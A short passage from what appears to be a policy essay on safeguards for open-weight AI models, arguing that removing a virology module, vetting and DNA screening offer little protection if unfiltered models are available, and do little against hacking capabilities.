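A small actor could also avoid the first two safeguards by downloading another developer's unfiltered model. If a comparable one is available, the missing module and the vetting do very little to protect the public, who must then rely mostly on screening. Filtering therefore needs to become a common standard among developers of the most capable open models. This would be easier to accept than a ban on open weights, because developers could keep publishing and most of their users would lose nothing they need.

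The combination would do almost nothing about hacking. The open model could still find software flaws, and neither DNA screening nor a missing virology module would stop someone from exploiting them. If the model could hack well enough to threaten power or water supplies, the developer would have to delay the release until operators had protected those systems, or keep that model hosted and publish a weaker one.
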